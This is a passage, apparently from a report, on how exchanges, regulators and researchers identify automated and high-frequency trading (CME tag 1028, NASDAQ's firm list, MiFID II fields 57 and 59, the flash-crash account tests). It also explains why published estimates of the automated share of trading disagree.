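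The SEC's treatment of flash orders also supports this view. A trading venue briefly shows these orders to selected traders before sending them elsewhere. Sussman put them at only 3 percent of share volume at their peak. The SEC had already proposed to ban most of them because it was concerned about who got to see them. For both proposals, understanding how a practice worked mattered more than knowing its share of the market.

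For other decisions, the SEC needed to know what particular kinds of firms did and when, which even an exact market share would not have shown. In its January release, for example, it asked the public whether HFT firms traded more or less in times of stress, whether they should have a duty to keep trading, and whether orders should have to stay open for at least a second.

At a meeting on June 2, 2010, recorded in the SEC's *Panel 2 Transcript* (2010), representatives of two fund managers disagreed about whether HFT firms should have a duty to keep trading. Kevin Cronin of Invesco said more information about HFT firms was needed immediately, and asked the SEC to consider giving them trading obligations like those of traditional intermediaries. David Cushing of Wellington Management warned against this, saying that firms often ignored such obligations when markets got really bad. To test either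 view, the SEC would have had to compare the same firms' trading on calm days and bad ones, and it still had no efficient way to do that across the stock market.

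## How can a machine's order be told from a person's?

An order to sell 200 shares at $30.00 contains the same price and quantity whether a trader typed it or a program generated it. An exchange or regulator can require the sender to declare which it was, or look for patterns that a person would be unlikely to produce. Exchanges, regulators and researchers have tried both approaches, with differing results. Some methods classify an execution algorithm selling a pension fund's 1,000,000 shares as automated, while others group it with small investors who enter orders by hand.

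### Tags on futures orders

CME, which runs the market for E-minis, relies on traders to declare whether each order is manual or automated. Their systems send orders as messages made up of numbered fields, or tags, and tag 1028 contains "Y" for a manual order or "N" for an automated one. According to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), the exchange has required this field since June 2011, a year after the flash crash, and made it a regulatory requirement in January 2020.

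CME defines automated orders as those "generated and/or routed without human intervention". An order is manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and all of it goes to the exchange at that moment.

Suppose a fund's trader decides to sell 5,000 E-minis. If the trader types in the order and sends all 5,000 at once, the order is tagged Y. If the trader types the same order into an execution algorithm, which then sends 100 orders of 50 contracts each, all 100 are tagged N. CME's guidance explicitly classifies these orders as automated because the algorithm generates their entry into the market. The tags differ even though a person decided to sell, and how much, in both cases.

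An order can also count as manual when a computer model determined the trade. The portfolio insurers of 1987 sold futures according to a computer model's formula. If a clerk today typed in each of those orders and sent it whole, it would count as manual. Tag 1028 therefore shows how an order reached the exchange, but not necessarily who or what decided to trade.

A trader may buy one futures contract by hand while a program sells a related one, and CME wants the purchase marked Y for manual and the sale marked N for automated. The correct mark is less clear when a program proposes an order and a person clicks to release it. CME treats "any order generated by a computer system" as automated, but the click could also count as direct entry by an individual.

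Another exchange, ICE Futures U.S., has required the same tag since October 2022 and defines automated entry in the same words. Its *Tag 1028 ("Manual Order Indicator") Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) exempts some messages, including mass quotes, which intermediaries' programs typically use to update many prices at once. A count of tagged orders could therefore leave out some of the most heavily automated activity. The exchange does not reject orders that lack the tag, though it may investigate them.

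A firm may send the wrong letter to cheat, and a badly configured system may send it by accident. The exchange has some ways to notice. At CME, a team running an automated system may send only automated orders under its user ID, so a Y, which marks a manual order, is a visible error there. A person who both trades manually and runs such a system needs a separate ID for each kind of order, according to guidance in CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017). Timing also helps, because a person can't type 50 orders in a second. But a program that sends one order every few minutes could pass for a person indefinitely.

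CME expects clearing firms, which guarantee traders' transactions, to verify that their customers fill in the tag correctly. Penalties for bad order data can be small. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023) records a $2,000 fine, under the same rule that covers the tag, for a firm that submitted wrong account numbers over three months.

### Lists of firms

An exchange knows which member sent each order, so it can classify firms instead of orders. NASDAQ did this for academic researchers. It identified 26 firms as high-frequency traders from what it knew of their trading and how they submitted orders, and marked their trades in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009. *Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) describes the resulting dataset, which shows for each trade whether the buyer and the seller were on the list and which of them had an order waiting in the book.

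This method captures all trades in those stocks that NASDAQ could attribute to a firm on its list, including any that an employee might have entered by hand. NASDAQ left out the high-frequency trading (HFT) desks of large brokerage firms, which mix trades for the firm with customers' orders, and small HFT firms that reached the market through specialized brokers. The data also cover only orders that traded, and most HFT orders never do.

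As with TABB's estimates, the trading outside the HFT category included automated orders, such as those from the pension fund's execution algorithm, as well as manual orders from people clicking on a broker's website.

Researchers can't check NASDAQ's choices or extend the list to later years, because the firms' identities are not public. A firm could have stayed off the list by trading through a broker that NASDAQ did not classify as HFT. In 2008 firms had no reason to do this, since being on the list had no consequences, but they would have one if a regulator attached a fee or a duty to the list.

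The EU's list of firms that use trading algorithms has legal consequences. These firms must notify their national regulator and the regulator of each venue where they use them. In its 2020 review, ESMA counted 246 notifications from home firms in 18 countries. A notification shows only that a firm does some algorithmic trading. Only members or participants of trading venues have to send one, so the list leaves out clients who run their own algorithms through a member's electronic connection.

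### Discounts for declaring

Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, offered its members a fee discount for declaring their computer-generated orders. The discount was part of its Automated Trading Programme, launched in December 2006, and applied to orders on Xetra, its electronic market. To qualify, trading software had to determine the price, size and timing of an order and send it to Xetra directly. Members outlined their strategies when they joined the programme, and the exchange checked their order patterns every month for signs of manual trading.

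The definition covered both execution algorithms and high-frequency trading programs, because both set the price, size and timing of individual orders. The pension fund's algorithm would have qualified if its broker had joined, but an order that a person sent in one piece would not have qualified.

The discount changed the likely direction of error. A firm gains nothing obvious from declaring an order automated under a tag like CME's, and it may prefer to avoid attention. A discount gives it a reason to declare every automated order and perhaps a few manual ones too. Suppose a member normally pays €100,000 a month in fees and would get 20 percent off if all of its orders qualified. If people place a tenth of the orders, passing them off as automated saves another €2,000 a month but risks the other €18,000 if the exchange finds out, which is probably not worth it for a large member.

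Small members left a bigger gap, because the discount increased with volume and a firm that traded little had less reason to apply. If it didn't apply, its automated orders looked the same as manual ones. Even so, researchers obtained marks on individual orders, which NASDAQ's list of firms could not provide. Hasbrouck and Saar cite five studies of algorithmic trading on Deutsche Börse.

### Clues in the messages

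Where orders aren't labelled as human or automated, researchers can look at how they behave. The simplest clue is an order's lifetime, the time between its arrival and its cancellation. People generally take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. The fastest traders in Hasbrouck and Saar's data, from October 2007 and June 2008, responded to a new price in two or three milliseconds. An order cancelled after 10 milliseconds because the price has moved almost certainly came from a program, but an order that stays in the book for an hour could have come from a person or a program.

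Another clue is the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders for each trade, though it depends heavily on what one counts. For the 351 large Nasdaq stocks in the 2007 sample, traders submitted an average of 45,508 limit orders per stock per day and canceled 40,943, while 3,791 incoming orders traded immediately. That makes 12 orders per trade, or about 23 if cancellations are counted too.

High ratios usually come from programs that update their prices constantly. A program that sends only orders for immediate execution can have a ratio of one, as can a person who does the same. Other researchers have used the total number of messages to gauge algorithmic trading as a whole, but this shows only roughly whether such trading is rising or falling. It does not give the percentage of trading that is algorithmic, because nobody knows how many messages the average program sends.

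A firm could stay below the message rate in the EU's legal test for HFT by spreading its messages across venues and instruments. The threshold is two messages a second in any one instrument or four a second on any one venue. A firm that sent three a second on each of five venues, and fewer than two a second in any one instrument, would send 15 a second in total without reaching either limit. ESMA has asked whether a fixed rate still makes sense as trading gets faster.

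#### Linked runs of orders

Hasbrouck and Saar looked for longer patterns in the data that NASDAQ sells to subscribers. These data show, to the millisecond, when each displayed order was added, canceled or executed, but don't name the trader. In one example from October 2007, somebody repeatedly offered 100 shares of ADC Telecommunications, canceled the offer and made a new one at a slightly different price, producing 142 messages in 77 seconds.

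To find such sequences, which they call strategic runs, they proceeded as follows:

1. Match each order with its own cancellation or execution, using the reference number in the data.
2. After a cancellation, look for a new order or a trade within 100 milliseconds, in the same direction and for the same number of shares. If there is one, assume that it came from the same program.
3. Repeat this until there is no further match.
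4. Keep only runs of at least 10 messages, since a long chain of false matches is unlikely.
5. For each stock, add up the time that all its runs were active during a ten-minute period, and divide by ten minutes.

The result is the average number of runs in progress at any moment. A run that lasts the full ten minutes adds 1. The ADC run lasted 77.4 of the 600 seconds, so it adds 0.129. Like a message count, this average measures the intensity of fast trading and cannot be converted into the share of trading that is automated.

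The matching is partly guesswork. It linked about 60 percent of cancellations in 2007 and 54 percent in 2008. In the 2007 sample, about half of the inferred gaps between a cancellation and the next message were a millisecond or less, far too short for a person to react.

Hasbrouck and Saar compared their measure with one based on NASDAQ's list of 26 firms, for 60 stocks in June 2008. When they ranked all the ten-minute periods by each measure, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the runs pick up much of the same activity. But both measures count amounts of trading rather than percentages, so some of the correlation could arise just because busy stocks tend to have more runs and more HFT trades than quiet ones. Both measures could also miss the same activity.

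Runs don't capture a strategy that only trades against other people's waiting orders, because it has no orders of its own in the book to cancel. They also miss hidden orders that never trade. Anyone who knew the rules could avoid detection by replacing a 100-share order with one for 101 shares, or by waiting 101 milliseconds before replacing it.

The opposite error is to count a fast execution algorithm as HFT. Another clue was that messages clustered around 10 to 30 milliseconds after the start of each second, and again at around 150. Hasbrouck and Saar think execution algorithms cause this by checking the market on a timer. They repeated their analysis without the runs that began in the first 150 milliseconds of a second, and separately without those that averaged more than five milliseconds between a cancellation and the next order. Their conclusions about market quality still held. They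 also note that publishing the pattern might lead designers to remove it by adding a small random delay.

### Naming the algorithm and the decision

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required traders on German exchanges to mark each order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. If a share price collapses, investigators can use this label to find every order from one program, which they could not do with a yes-or-no label. But the label does not show whether the algorithm decided to sell the share or only chose when to send each part of a sale that a person had decided on.

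Under MiFID II, a set of EU rules that took effect in January 2018, an investment firm must report each transaction to its regulator by the end of the next working day. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell the instrument. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the venue and setting the conditions of the order.

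The UK kept both fields after leaving the EU, and the rules are in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* covers field 57, and *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* covers field 59.

Following the worked examples in ESMA's *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016), a firm would fill in the fields like this:

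| Situation | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution |
|---|---|---|
| HFT program trades for its own firm | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Manager chooses a share for a client who has left the choice to the firm; the firm's algorithm buys it | Person | Algorithm |
| Firm's model chooses the share for that client; a trader at the firm buys it by hand | Algorithm | Person |
| Broker's algorithm carries out a pension fund's order on the fund's behalf | Blank | Algorithm |
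| Client dictates all the details of the trade, including the venue | Blank | "NORE", a code meaning that nobody in the firm decided |

Of all the methods, field 57 comes closest to recording delegated authority. It distinguishes the HFT program from the pension fund's algorithm, whereas CME's tag would be N for both.

However, firms have a lot of freedom in how they fill in the fields. Suppose a trader chooses the venue and a program chooses the price and timing. The firm must name whichever was "primarily responsible" for the execution, under criteria it sets itself in advance. One firm may name the trader and another the program. If all their trades worked this way, the reported share of automated execution would be zero at one firm and 100 percent at the other, and both would be following the rules.

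The fields also cover only decisions made inside the firm. If a client's own program picks the shares and dictates how to trade them, the broker leaves field 57 blank and enters NORE in field 59, as it would if the client had phoned in the same instructions. When a firm fills a client's order from its own inventory, the rules treat the firm as having made an investment decision, so it must complete field 57 even if the client started the trade.

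The EU's general definition of algorithmic trading excludes programs that only route orders to venues. Such programs can still appear in field 59, because choosing a venue counts as an execution decision. A count based on this field could therefore include trades that are not algorithmic under the general definition. CME's wording does include automated routing.

Each algorithm's identifying code must be unique to a particular set of program code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. The number of identifying codes is a poor measure of how much a firm has automated, since one large program may do more than 50 small ones.

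Transaction reports cover only completed trades, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) requires trading venues to keep the same two pieces of information for every order, including those that never trade, and to provide them to regulators on request. The main purpose is to catch market abuse. According to a recital to the transaction-reporting rules, reproduced by Lexaris, the people or algorithms that make investment decisions may be responsible for such abuse. An investigator who finds the source of a suspicious trade can ask the firm about it, so differences in how firms assign responsibility matter much less to the investigator than to someone totalling activity across the whole market.

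The reports also cost firms money to produce. ESMA's *Transaction reporting* (2026) lists "deprioritising" some of the reports' fields as one of its measures to reduce the burden.

Neither field shows an algorithm's limits. A program allowed to buy 200 shares and one allowed to build a $300 million position would both appear as a code. To learn their limits, a regulator would have to ask the firm for its settings.

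### Sorting accounts by their positions

None of these declarations was available for E-minis on May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash. But CME gave the CFTC, the futures regulator, an audit trail that showed the buyer's and seller's accounts, price, quantity and time to the nearest second for each trade. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used it in *The Flash Crash* to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

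They began with intermediaries, who should trade a lot and hold little. To identify them they used the three days before the crash, May 3 to 5, so that an account's behavior in the crash could not affect its label. Each day had 405 minutes of trading, and they counted every account's position as zero at the start of the day. Let *V* be the number of contracts an account traded that day, *E* its position at the end of the day, and *P*ₜ its position at the end of minute *t*. An intermediary had to pass three tests:

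- **Volume:** *V* ≥ 10 on at least one of the three days.
- **End-of-day position:** |*E*| ÷ *V* ≤ 5%, on average over the three days.
- **Position during the day:** √[ (1/405) × Σ ((*P*ₜ − *E*) ÷ *V*)² ] ≤ 0.5%, on average over the three days, where Σ adds up all 405 minutes.

The last formula measures how far the account's position typically was from its closing position. For each minute, it takes the difference between the two as a percentage of the day's volume. It then squares these percentages, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large differences extra weight.

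The 16 intermediaries with the most trades over the three days became "High Frequency Traders". The others became "Market Makers".

An invented account, A, belongs to an HFT firm. Each day it buys 20,100 contracts and sells 19,900, so its volume is 40,000 and it ends the day holding 200. Until the last minute, it always holds either 320 or 80 contracts, 120 more or less than its closing position.

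Account A easily passes the volume test. Its end-of-day position is 200 ÷ 40,000, or 0.5 percent of volume, under the 5 percent limit. Its typical distance from that position is 120 ÷ 40,000, or 0.3 percent, under the 0.5 percent limit. Account A is therefore an intermediary. If it is also among the 16 with the most trades, it is a High Frequency Trader.

Account B, also invented, belongs to a mutual fund. Its execution algorithm sells 10 contracts a minute throughout each of the three days, for a total of 4,050 a day. Because it never buys, its end-of-day position is 100 percent of volume. It is 4,040 contracts away from its final position after the first minute and about 2,000 away near the middle of the day. The formula gives a typical distance of 57.6 percent, more than 100 times the limit. Account B passes the volume test but fails the other two.

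Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the remaining accounts separately for each day, including May 6. An account that traded fewer than 10 contracts was a "Small Trader". An account that traded at least 10 was a "Fundamental Seller" if it ended the day with a net sale of at least 15 percent of its volume, or a "Fundamental Buyer" if it ended with a net purchase of that size. The rest were "Opportunistic Traders".

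Account B is therefore a Fundamental Seller, even though a machine placed all its orders. A person who sold 4,050 contracts by hand would get the same label. The mutual fund whose algorithm set out to sell 75,000 E-minis on May 6 would also get it, since the fund sold far more than it bought that day. This suits the study, because Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to know how intermediaries responded to heavy selling by others. But anyone who treated the High Frequency Traders' volume as the automated share of trading would leave out the most important algorithm of the day.

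The High Frequency Trader label isn't a direct measure of speed either. The data omit canceled orders and record times only to the second. The rule takes the 16 most active intermediaries, so it would apply the label to 16 people in an old trading pit if enough of them passed the tests.

There are good reasons to think the label fits here. The 16 accounts stood well apart from the next most active, and on average they traded about 30 times as often as the Market Makers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Clark-Joseph, which applied the same rules to data that included unexecuted orders and confirmed that these accounts sent messages within milliseconds. The cutoffs suit the E-mini in one week of 2010, and Kirilenko and colleagues warn that other markets may need different ones.

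The tests were devised after the trading took place, so traders could not have gamed them. If a regulator used the tests to impose duties on HFT firms, a firm could try to avoid them by buying through one account and selling through another. The accounts would then look like a Fundamental Buyer and a Fundamental Seller, even though the program traded exactly as before. The regulator would have to link accounts to their owners before applying the tests.

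### The methods compared

The last column shows how each method would treat the execution algorithm selling for a fund, whether in shares or futures.

| Method | Data needed | Who declares | What it measures | A fund's execution algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CME and ICE Tag 1028 | Tagged orders | Sender of the order | Automation of order entry | Automated |
| NASDAQ's list | Trades with members' identities | Nobody; the exchange chooses the firms | Trading by known HFT firms, a rough guide to speed | Non-HFT |
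| Deutsche Börse's discount | Orders marked under the programme | Member, for lower fees | Automation of price, size and timing | Automated, if the broker joined |
| Order lifetimes and order-to-trade ratios | Orders, cancellations and trades | Nobody | Speed and message activity | Depends on how it trades |
| Linked runs | Orders, cancellations and trades, timed to the millisecond | Nobody | Speed | Usually left out, unless it is very fast |
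| German algorithm labels | Labeled orders | Trader | Automation, and which program | Automated, with its own label |
| MiFID II fields 57 and 59 | Transaction reports or venues' order records | Investment firm | Automation, and part of authority: which decision, but not the limits | Field 57 blank, field 59 algorithm |
| Kirilenko and colleagues' tests | Trades with account codes | Nobody | Positions and number of trades; none of the three directly | Fundamental Seller or Buyer |

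## What share was automated, and why do the figures disagree?

Between late 2016 and late 2018, programs accounted for about 70 percent of the contracts traded on CME's futures markets. For the E-mini alone, the same records give 55, 73 or 90 percent, depending on the counting method. Published figures for stock trading differ even more, and many cover only high-frequency trading (HFT).

### Futures, 2014 to 2018

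The most complete count is in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* by Haynes and Roberts (2019), two researchers at the CFTC. They used CME transaction records that mark each side of an electronic trade as manual or automated, and compared the two years from November 2014 to October 2016 with the two years from November 2016 to October 2018. The table shows automated volume as a percentage of each group's own volume, then of all CME volume.

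| Product group | Of the group, 2014–16 | Of the group, 2016–18 | Of all volume, 2014–16 | Of all volume, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies (FX) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Equities | 71.6% | 73.7% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.3% | 34.5% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
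| Rarely traded products | 66.1% | 22.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| **Total** | | | **about 65%** | **about 70%** |

In the later period, orders entered by hand made up about 26 percent of volume. The remaining 3 to 4 percent traded in the pits or in large, privately arranged deals.

Interest-rate futures have the most weight in the total because they make up nearly half of CME's volume. Their rise of 4.4 points added about 2 points to the total, while the much larger rise in metals added only about 0.4. The total would still have risen by about 5 points if every group had kept its earlier weight, so a shift toward more automated products does not explain the increase.

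The automated share also varied widely between products. It was zero for electricity futures, which traded entirely outside the electronic market, 23 percent for dairy futures, and 85 percent for the main currencies. Among rarely traded products, the automated share fell sharply because the part of their volume traded outside the electronic market rose from 22 to 65 percent. The figures are based on the number of contracts, so a corn contract counts as much as an E-mini, which is worth far more.

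The automated share of trading can fall while automated volume rises. In the E-mini NASDAQ-100, a similar contract on an index dominated by technology companies, the automated share fell from 77.1 to 74.0 percent because manual trading grew faster. Automated volume still rose from about 103 million to 130 million contracts, as total volume grew from 134 million to 176 million. In the E-mini S&P 500, by contrast, the automated share rose from 70.3 to 72.9 percent while automated volume fell from about 626 million to 580 million contracts.

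A separate study by the CFTC's market intelligence branch counted transactions instead of contracts. It put the automated share at 91 percent for currency futures and more than two-thirds for livestock, according to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*. Haynes and Roberts measured volume and found 84.4 percent for currency futures and 59.5 percent for livestock. The two studies cover somewhat different products, but the choice of unit probably explains part of the gap. If programs make ten trades of one contract each and people make one trade of ten contracts, programs account for 10 of the 11 transactions but half of the volume.

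A person may have decided on the trades in the 91 percent, so Gizmodo went too far in describing it as trading with "nary a human involved".

The CFTC also found that end-of-day volatility did not rise with automation, which is some evidence against the fear that programs make prices generally more volatile. But a measure based on closing prices misses swings that reverse before the close, such as a 5 percent drop in an index at lunchtime that recovers by the end of the day.

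### Two sides to every trade

Suppose 100 shares change hands. Machines are on both sides of the trade for 20 of them and on one side for 48.5, while people trade the other 31.5 among themselves. Machines therefore take part in 68.5 percent of the volume.

But each of the 100 shares was both bought and sold, so there are 200 sides. Machines account for 2 × 20 + 48.5 = 88.5 of these, or 44.25 percent. In general, if machines are on both sides of *B* percent of volume and on one side of *O* percent, they take part in *B* + *O* percent of volume and make up *B* + *O*/2 percent of the two-sided total. Both percentages are correct, but only the second can be added to the human share to make 100.

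This explains an apparent contradiction in the data on NASDAQ's list of 26 high-frequency trading firms. *High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Market Quality* (Brogaard 2010) found that these firms took part in trades making up 68.5 percent of dollar volume in 120 stocks during 2008, 2009 and one week of February 2010. *Predictability in Order Flow* (Hirschey 2012) put high-frequency traders at roughly 40 percent of NASDAQ's dollar volume in 2009.

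Brogaard's more detailed figures show how close the two results are. The 26 firms sent the incoming order in 42.8 percent of dollar volume and had the waiting order in 41.1 percent. These shares add up to 83.9 percent, but the firms took part in only 68.5 percent of volume. The sum is 15.4 points higher because it counts trades between two of the firms twice, so the firms were on both sides of 15.4 percent of volume and on one side of 53.1 percent. When both sides of every trade are counted, their share was half of 83.9 percent, or about 42 percent. Hirschey's data cover all the stocks traded on NASDAQ, and perhaps a slightly different list of firms, so a small difference between the results is not surprising.

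If orders had met at random, the 26 firms would have been on both sides of about 17.6 percent of volume (42.8 percent of 41.1 percent). Brogaard found that they traded with each other less than chance would predict, and took this as a sign that their strategies were more alike than other traders'. Firms that want to buy at the same moment can't buy from each other. The firms' overall share doesn't show this, however it is counted.

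Neither figure applies to US share trading as a whole. Hirschey reports that in 2009 NASDAQ handled about 36 percent of dollar volume in NASDAQ-listed shares and 17 percent in NYSE-listed shares. Few orders from small investors reached NASDAQ directly. The broker Charles Schwab, for example, sent more than 90 percent of its customers' orders to the bank UBS, which filled them itself.

The same arithmetic works for futures. In this table the first row is the invented example, the second covers only HFT firms, and the others cover all automated trading:

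| Market | Both sides | One side | Neither | Takes part in | Two-sided total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 48.5% | 31.5% | 68.5% | 44.25% |
| HFT firms on NASDAQ, 2008–10, by dollar volume | 15.4% | 53.1% | 31.5% | 68.5% | 42% |
| E-mini, 2014–16, by contracts | 50.6% | 39.3% | 9.9% | 89.9% | 70.3% |
| E-mini, 2016–18, by contracts | 55.3% | 35.1% | 8.9% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
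| Corn futures, 2016–18, by contracts | 29.0% | 46.9% | 20.4% | 75.9% | 52.5% |
| Yen futures, 2016–18, by contracts | 80.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 97.1% | 88.6% |

The choice of count also changes how fast automation seems to be growing, so people can quote whichever figure suits their argument. Between the two periods, the share of E-mini volume with a program on at least one side rose by half a percentage point, while the share with programs on both sides rose by 4.7 percentage points.

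The two-year averages also hide a reversal within the later period, when machine-machine trading in the E-mini fell and trades involving people increased. Haynes and Roberts left the reason for future study.

### Different kinds of trade

In the E-mini in 2016–18, programs accounted for 77 percent of outright volume but only 32 percent of spread volume. An outright trade is a purchase or sale of futures with one expiry date. A spread trade combines two as a package, such as selling June E-minis and buying September ones. Investors often use spreads to "roll" a position, replacing a contract that is about to expire with a later one.

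Automation is less useful for a roll. The fund wants to keep its existing exposure and isn't predicting whether the market will rise or fall in the next second. The price gap between June and September also usually moves much less than the index does, so a person can enter the order and wait. Manual trading in the E-mini therefore rises every time contracts approach expiry, and a sample taken in one of those weeks would understate the usual automated share. The effect on the two-year average is modest because spreads made up only about 8 percent of E-mini volume.

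In Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on short-term US interest rates, however, most spread trading was automated. Almost half of volume matched one spread order with another. By the same calculation as before, programs accounted for about 75 percent of that volume, compared with about 70 percent when both sides were outright orders. Firms evidently find it worthwhile to automate spread trading where it is large and constant.

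The automated share also varies with the size of the trader. Haynes and Roberts called an account large on any day when it made up at least 0.5 percent of a product's volume. In the E-mini in 2016–18, only 424 accounts were ever large, but they produced more than half of the volume, and about 93 percent of their trading was automated. For the roughly 116,000 small accounts, the automated share was 47 percent. A survey that asked account holders how they traded and weighted every answer equally would probably find that manual trading was still common.

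Volume also gives extra weight to traders who resell quickly. A pension fund that buys 100 contracts and keeps them for a year adds 100 to the total of contracts bought and sold. An intermediary that buys and resells 100 contracts thirty times in a day adds 6,000, although it never holds more than 100. In the E-mini, about 65 percent of large accounts' volume came from automated buying and selling that cancelled out within a minute. A high automated share of volume therefore does not mean that programs control a similar share of investors' money.

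### Two answers from the same 100 stocks

In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), ESMA deliberately published two estimates of high-frequency trading (HFT), 24 and 43 percent of the value traded. The paper examined 100 stocks from nine EU countries on 12 trading venues in May 2013, using data on about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages. Both estimates cover only HFT, not all algorithmic trading.

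The 24 percent figure counts all trading by 20 of 394 trading groups, which were classified as HFT firms using company websites, press articles, industry events and sometimes the advice of supervisors. It excludes trading by anyone else.

The 43 percent figure is based on how long orders lasted. It includes all of a group's trading in a stock if the fastest tenth of the group's order changes and cancellations in that stock took less than 100 milliseconds.

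The 24 percent figure includes about 5 points for trading by the 20 HFT firms in stocks where they did not pass the speed test. The 43 percent figure leaves out those 5 points but adds 22 points for investment banks and 2 for other firms.

Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the banks, which ran fast trading desks alongside slower business for clients. Suppose a bank's fast desk trades €1 million of a stock, while its brokers trade €9 million of it for pension funds. The list of firms counts none of this as HFT, while the speed test counts all €10 million if the fast desk cancels enough orders quickly. Neither method can give the correct figure of €1 million. Bouveret and colleagues considered separating the banks' own trading from their clients' but found that the data were not good enough.

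The speed limit was also a matter of judgment, because nothing in the data marks the point where high-frequency trading (HFT) begins. HFT's share of value would have been 37 percent with a limit of 50 milliseconds and 60 percent with a limit of 500 milliseconds.

The unit made as much difference as the method:

| HFT's share of | List of firms | Speed of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
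| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

HFT firms made smaller trades than others, so their share of trades was higher than their share of value. They also sent many more orders for each trade, which made their share of orders higher still. The Irish Stock Exchange had the widest range of figures. HFT accounted for 8 percent of value there when identified by the list of firms, and 87 percent of orders when identified by the speed test.

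Bouveret and colleagues treat 24 percent as a lower bound and 43 percent as a likely upper bound. Those bounds are reasonable for the whole sample but do not hold for every exchange. On Borsa Italiana, the list of firms gave 25 percent of value and the speed test only 20 percent. In Spain, the list gave zero and the speed test 32 percent. None of the 20 firms on the list was a direct member of the Spanish exchange, so the list missed any trading they did there through a broker.

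### The newest figures

Recent official percentages are scarce. The CFTC figures above end in October 2018. CME has since made the automated mark a regulatory requirement, so the records needed to update them should exist. The NASDAQ data on US shares end in February 2010.

The EU share turnover figures that ESMA published in April 2026 don't separate trading by programs from trading by people. Although it isn't a measurement, the best recent official guide is probably ESMA's remark that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

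India's newer figures come from the National Stock Exchange (NSE), not the regulator. NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over*, quoting NSE data, puts algorithms at 54 percent of share trading in the year to March 2025 and 57 percent in April 2025. For futures and options, it gives nearly 70 percent for the year. The article switches between "trades" and "volume", so the unit is uncertain. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that algorithms account for more than half of share volume at the NSE and around 40 percent at BSE. It adds that few small investors use algorithms.

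Two later NSE figures could be mistaken for updates. Mampatta (2026), in *On the way out?*, reports that systems operated by brokers' dealers fell from more than 60 percent of share turnover in the year to March 2015 to about 25 percent in the year to March 2026. The other 75 percent is not all traded by programs, because it includes orders that investors place themselves in phone apps. One of the shrinking systems is called the National Exchange for Automated Trading, although dealers operate it.

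The other figure is the share of turnover from colocation, in which traders place their servers beside the exchange's own. Colocation reached a record 43.4 percent of share turnover in the financial year that began in April 2026, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). An order from such a server very probably comes from a program, but many algorithms run elsewhere, which would explain why the colocation figure is lower than the algorithmic share of a year earlier.

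China Daily's *CSRC chairman outlines strengthening oversight of algorithmic trading* (2026) gives no percentage for China. Wu Qing, chairman of the China Securities Regulatory Commission, only called algorithmic trading an important method in major markets, including China's. The legal scholar Lü does cite statistics, with separate ones for program traders' share of turnover and for the value of the shares they hold.

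Even good figures for China and Europe would be hard to compare, because the definitions of high-frequency trading differ. In China, an account counts as high-frequency if it submits and cancels 300 or more orders in a second or 20,000 in a day, according to Conventus Law. Germany's 2013 law set its daily threshold at 75,000 messages and added tests of the firm's equipment and methods. A trader who sent 50,000 messages in a day would therefore be high-frequency under China's rule but not under Germany's.

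### When the share stops moving

In yen futures, programs took part in 97 percent of volume by 2016–18, so even full automation could have raised that figure by only 3 points. Firms could also have given their programs far more authority without changing the figure.

The pension fund that wants to sell 1,000,000 shares at $30 shows why. Suppose it hands over the work in stages:

| Stage | Who decides to sell | What the program may do | Automated share of the fund's orders |
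|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Nothing; a trader types every order | 0% |
| 2 | Manager | Split the sale into pieces, at $29 or more | 100% |
| 3 | Manager | Split the sale into pieces, at any price | 100% |
| 4 | Program | Choose which of the fund's shares to sell, how many and at what price | 100% |

The share jumps at stage 2 and then stays the same. At stage 3, the most the fund can lose against the starting price rises from $1 million to $30 million, and at stage 4 the program's authority extends to everything the fund owns. The orders already looked automated, and neither change alters how they look.

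The automated share saturates once nearly every order passes through software, and after that it no longer reflects further delegation. Haynes and Roberts found that in several futures markets, the share of volume that traded within 100 milliseconds of the waiting order's arrival kept growing even where the level of automation was flat. Speed isn't authority, but this shows that programs' behavior can change while their share of trading does not.

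The share is more useful at lower levels. Its rise from 54 to 68 percent in metals futures over two years clearly reflected some change, but the cause is ambiguous. Haynes and Roberts think the general growth in machine-machine trading came mostly from manual traders switching to programs or from already automated firms trading more. Only the first would mean that anyone had newly handed over order entry. The second would raise the share even if no firm changed its programs' permissions.

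How soon the automated share reaches saturation depends on how automation is defined. Under ESMA's broad definition, a market could reach 100 percent while people still approved every order. Under CME's, about a quarter of volume was still manual in 2018. A narrower definition would count only trades that a program decided to make, which field 57 of the EU's transaction reports identifies. That share would take longer to saturate, and it would show the move from stage 3 to stage 4, but not the removal of the $29 limit.

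## What did the flash crash of 6 May 2010 reveal?

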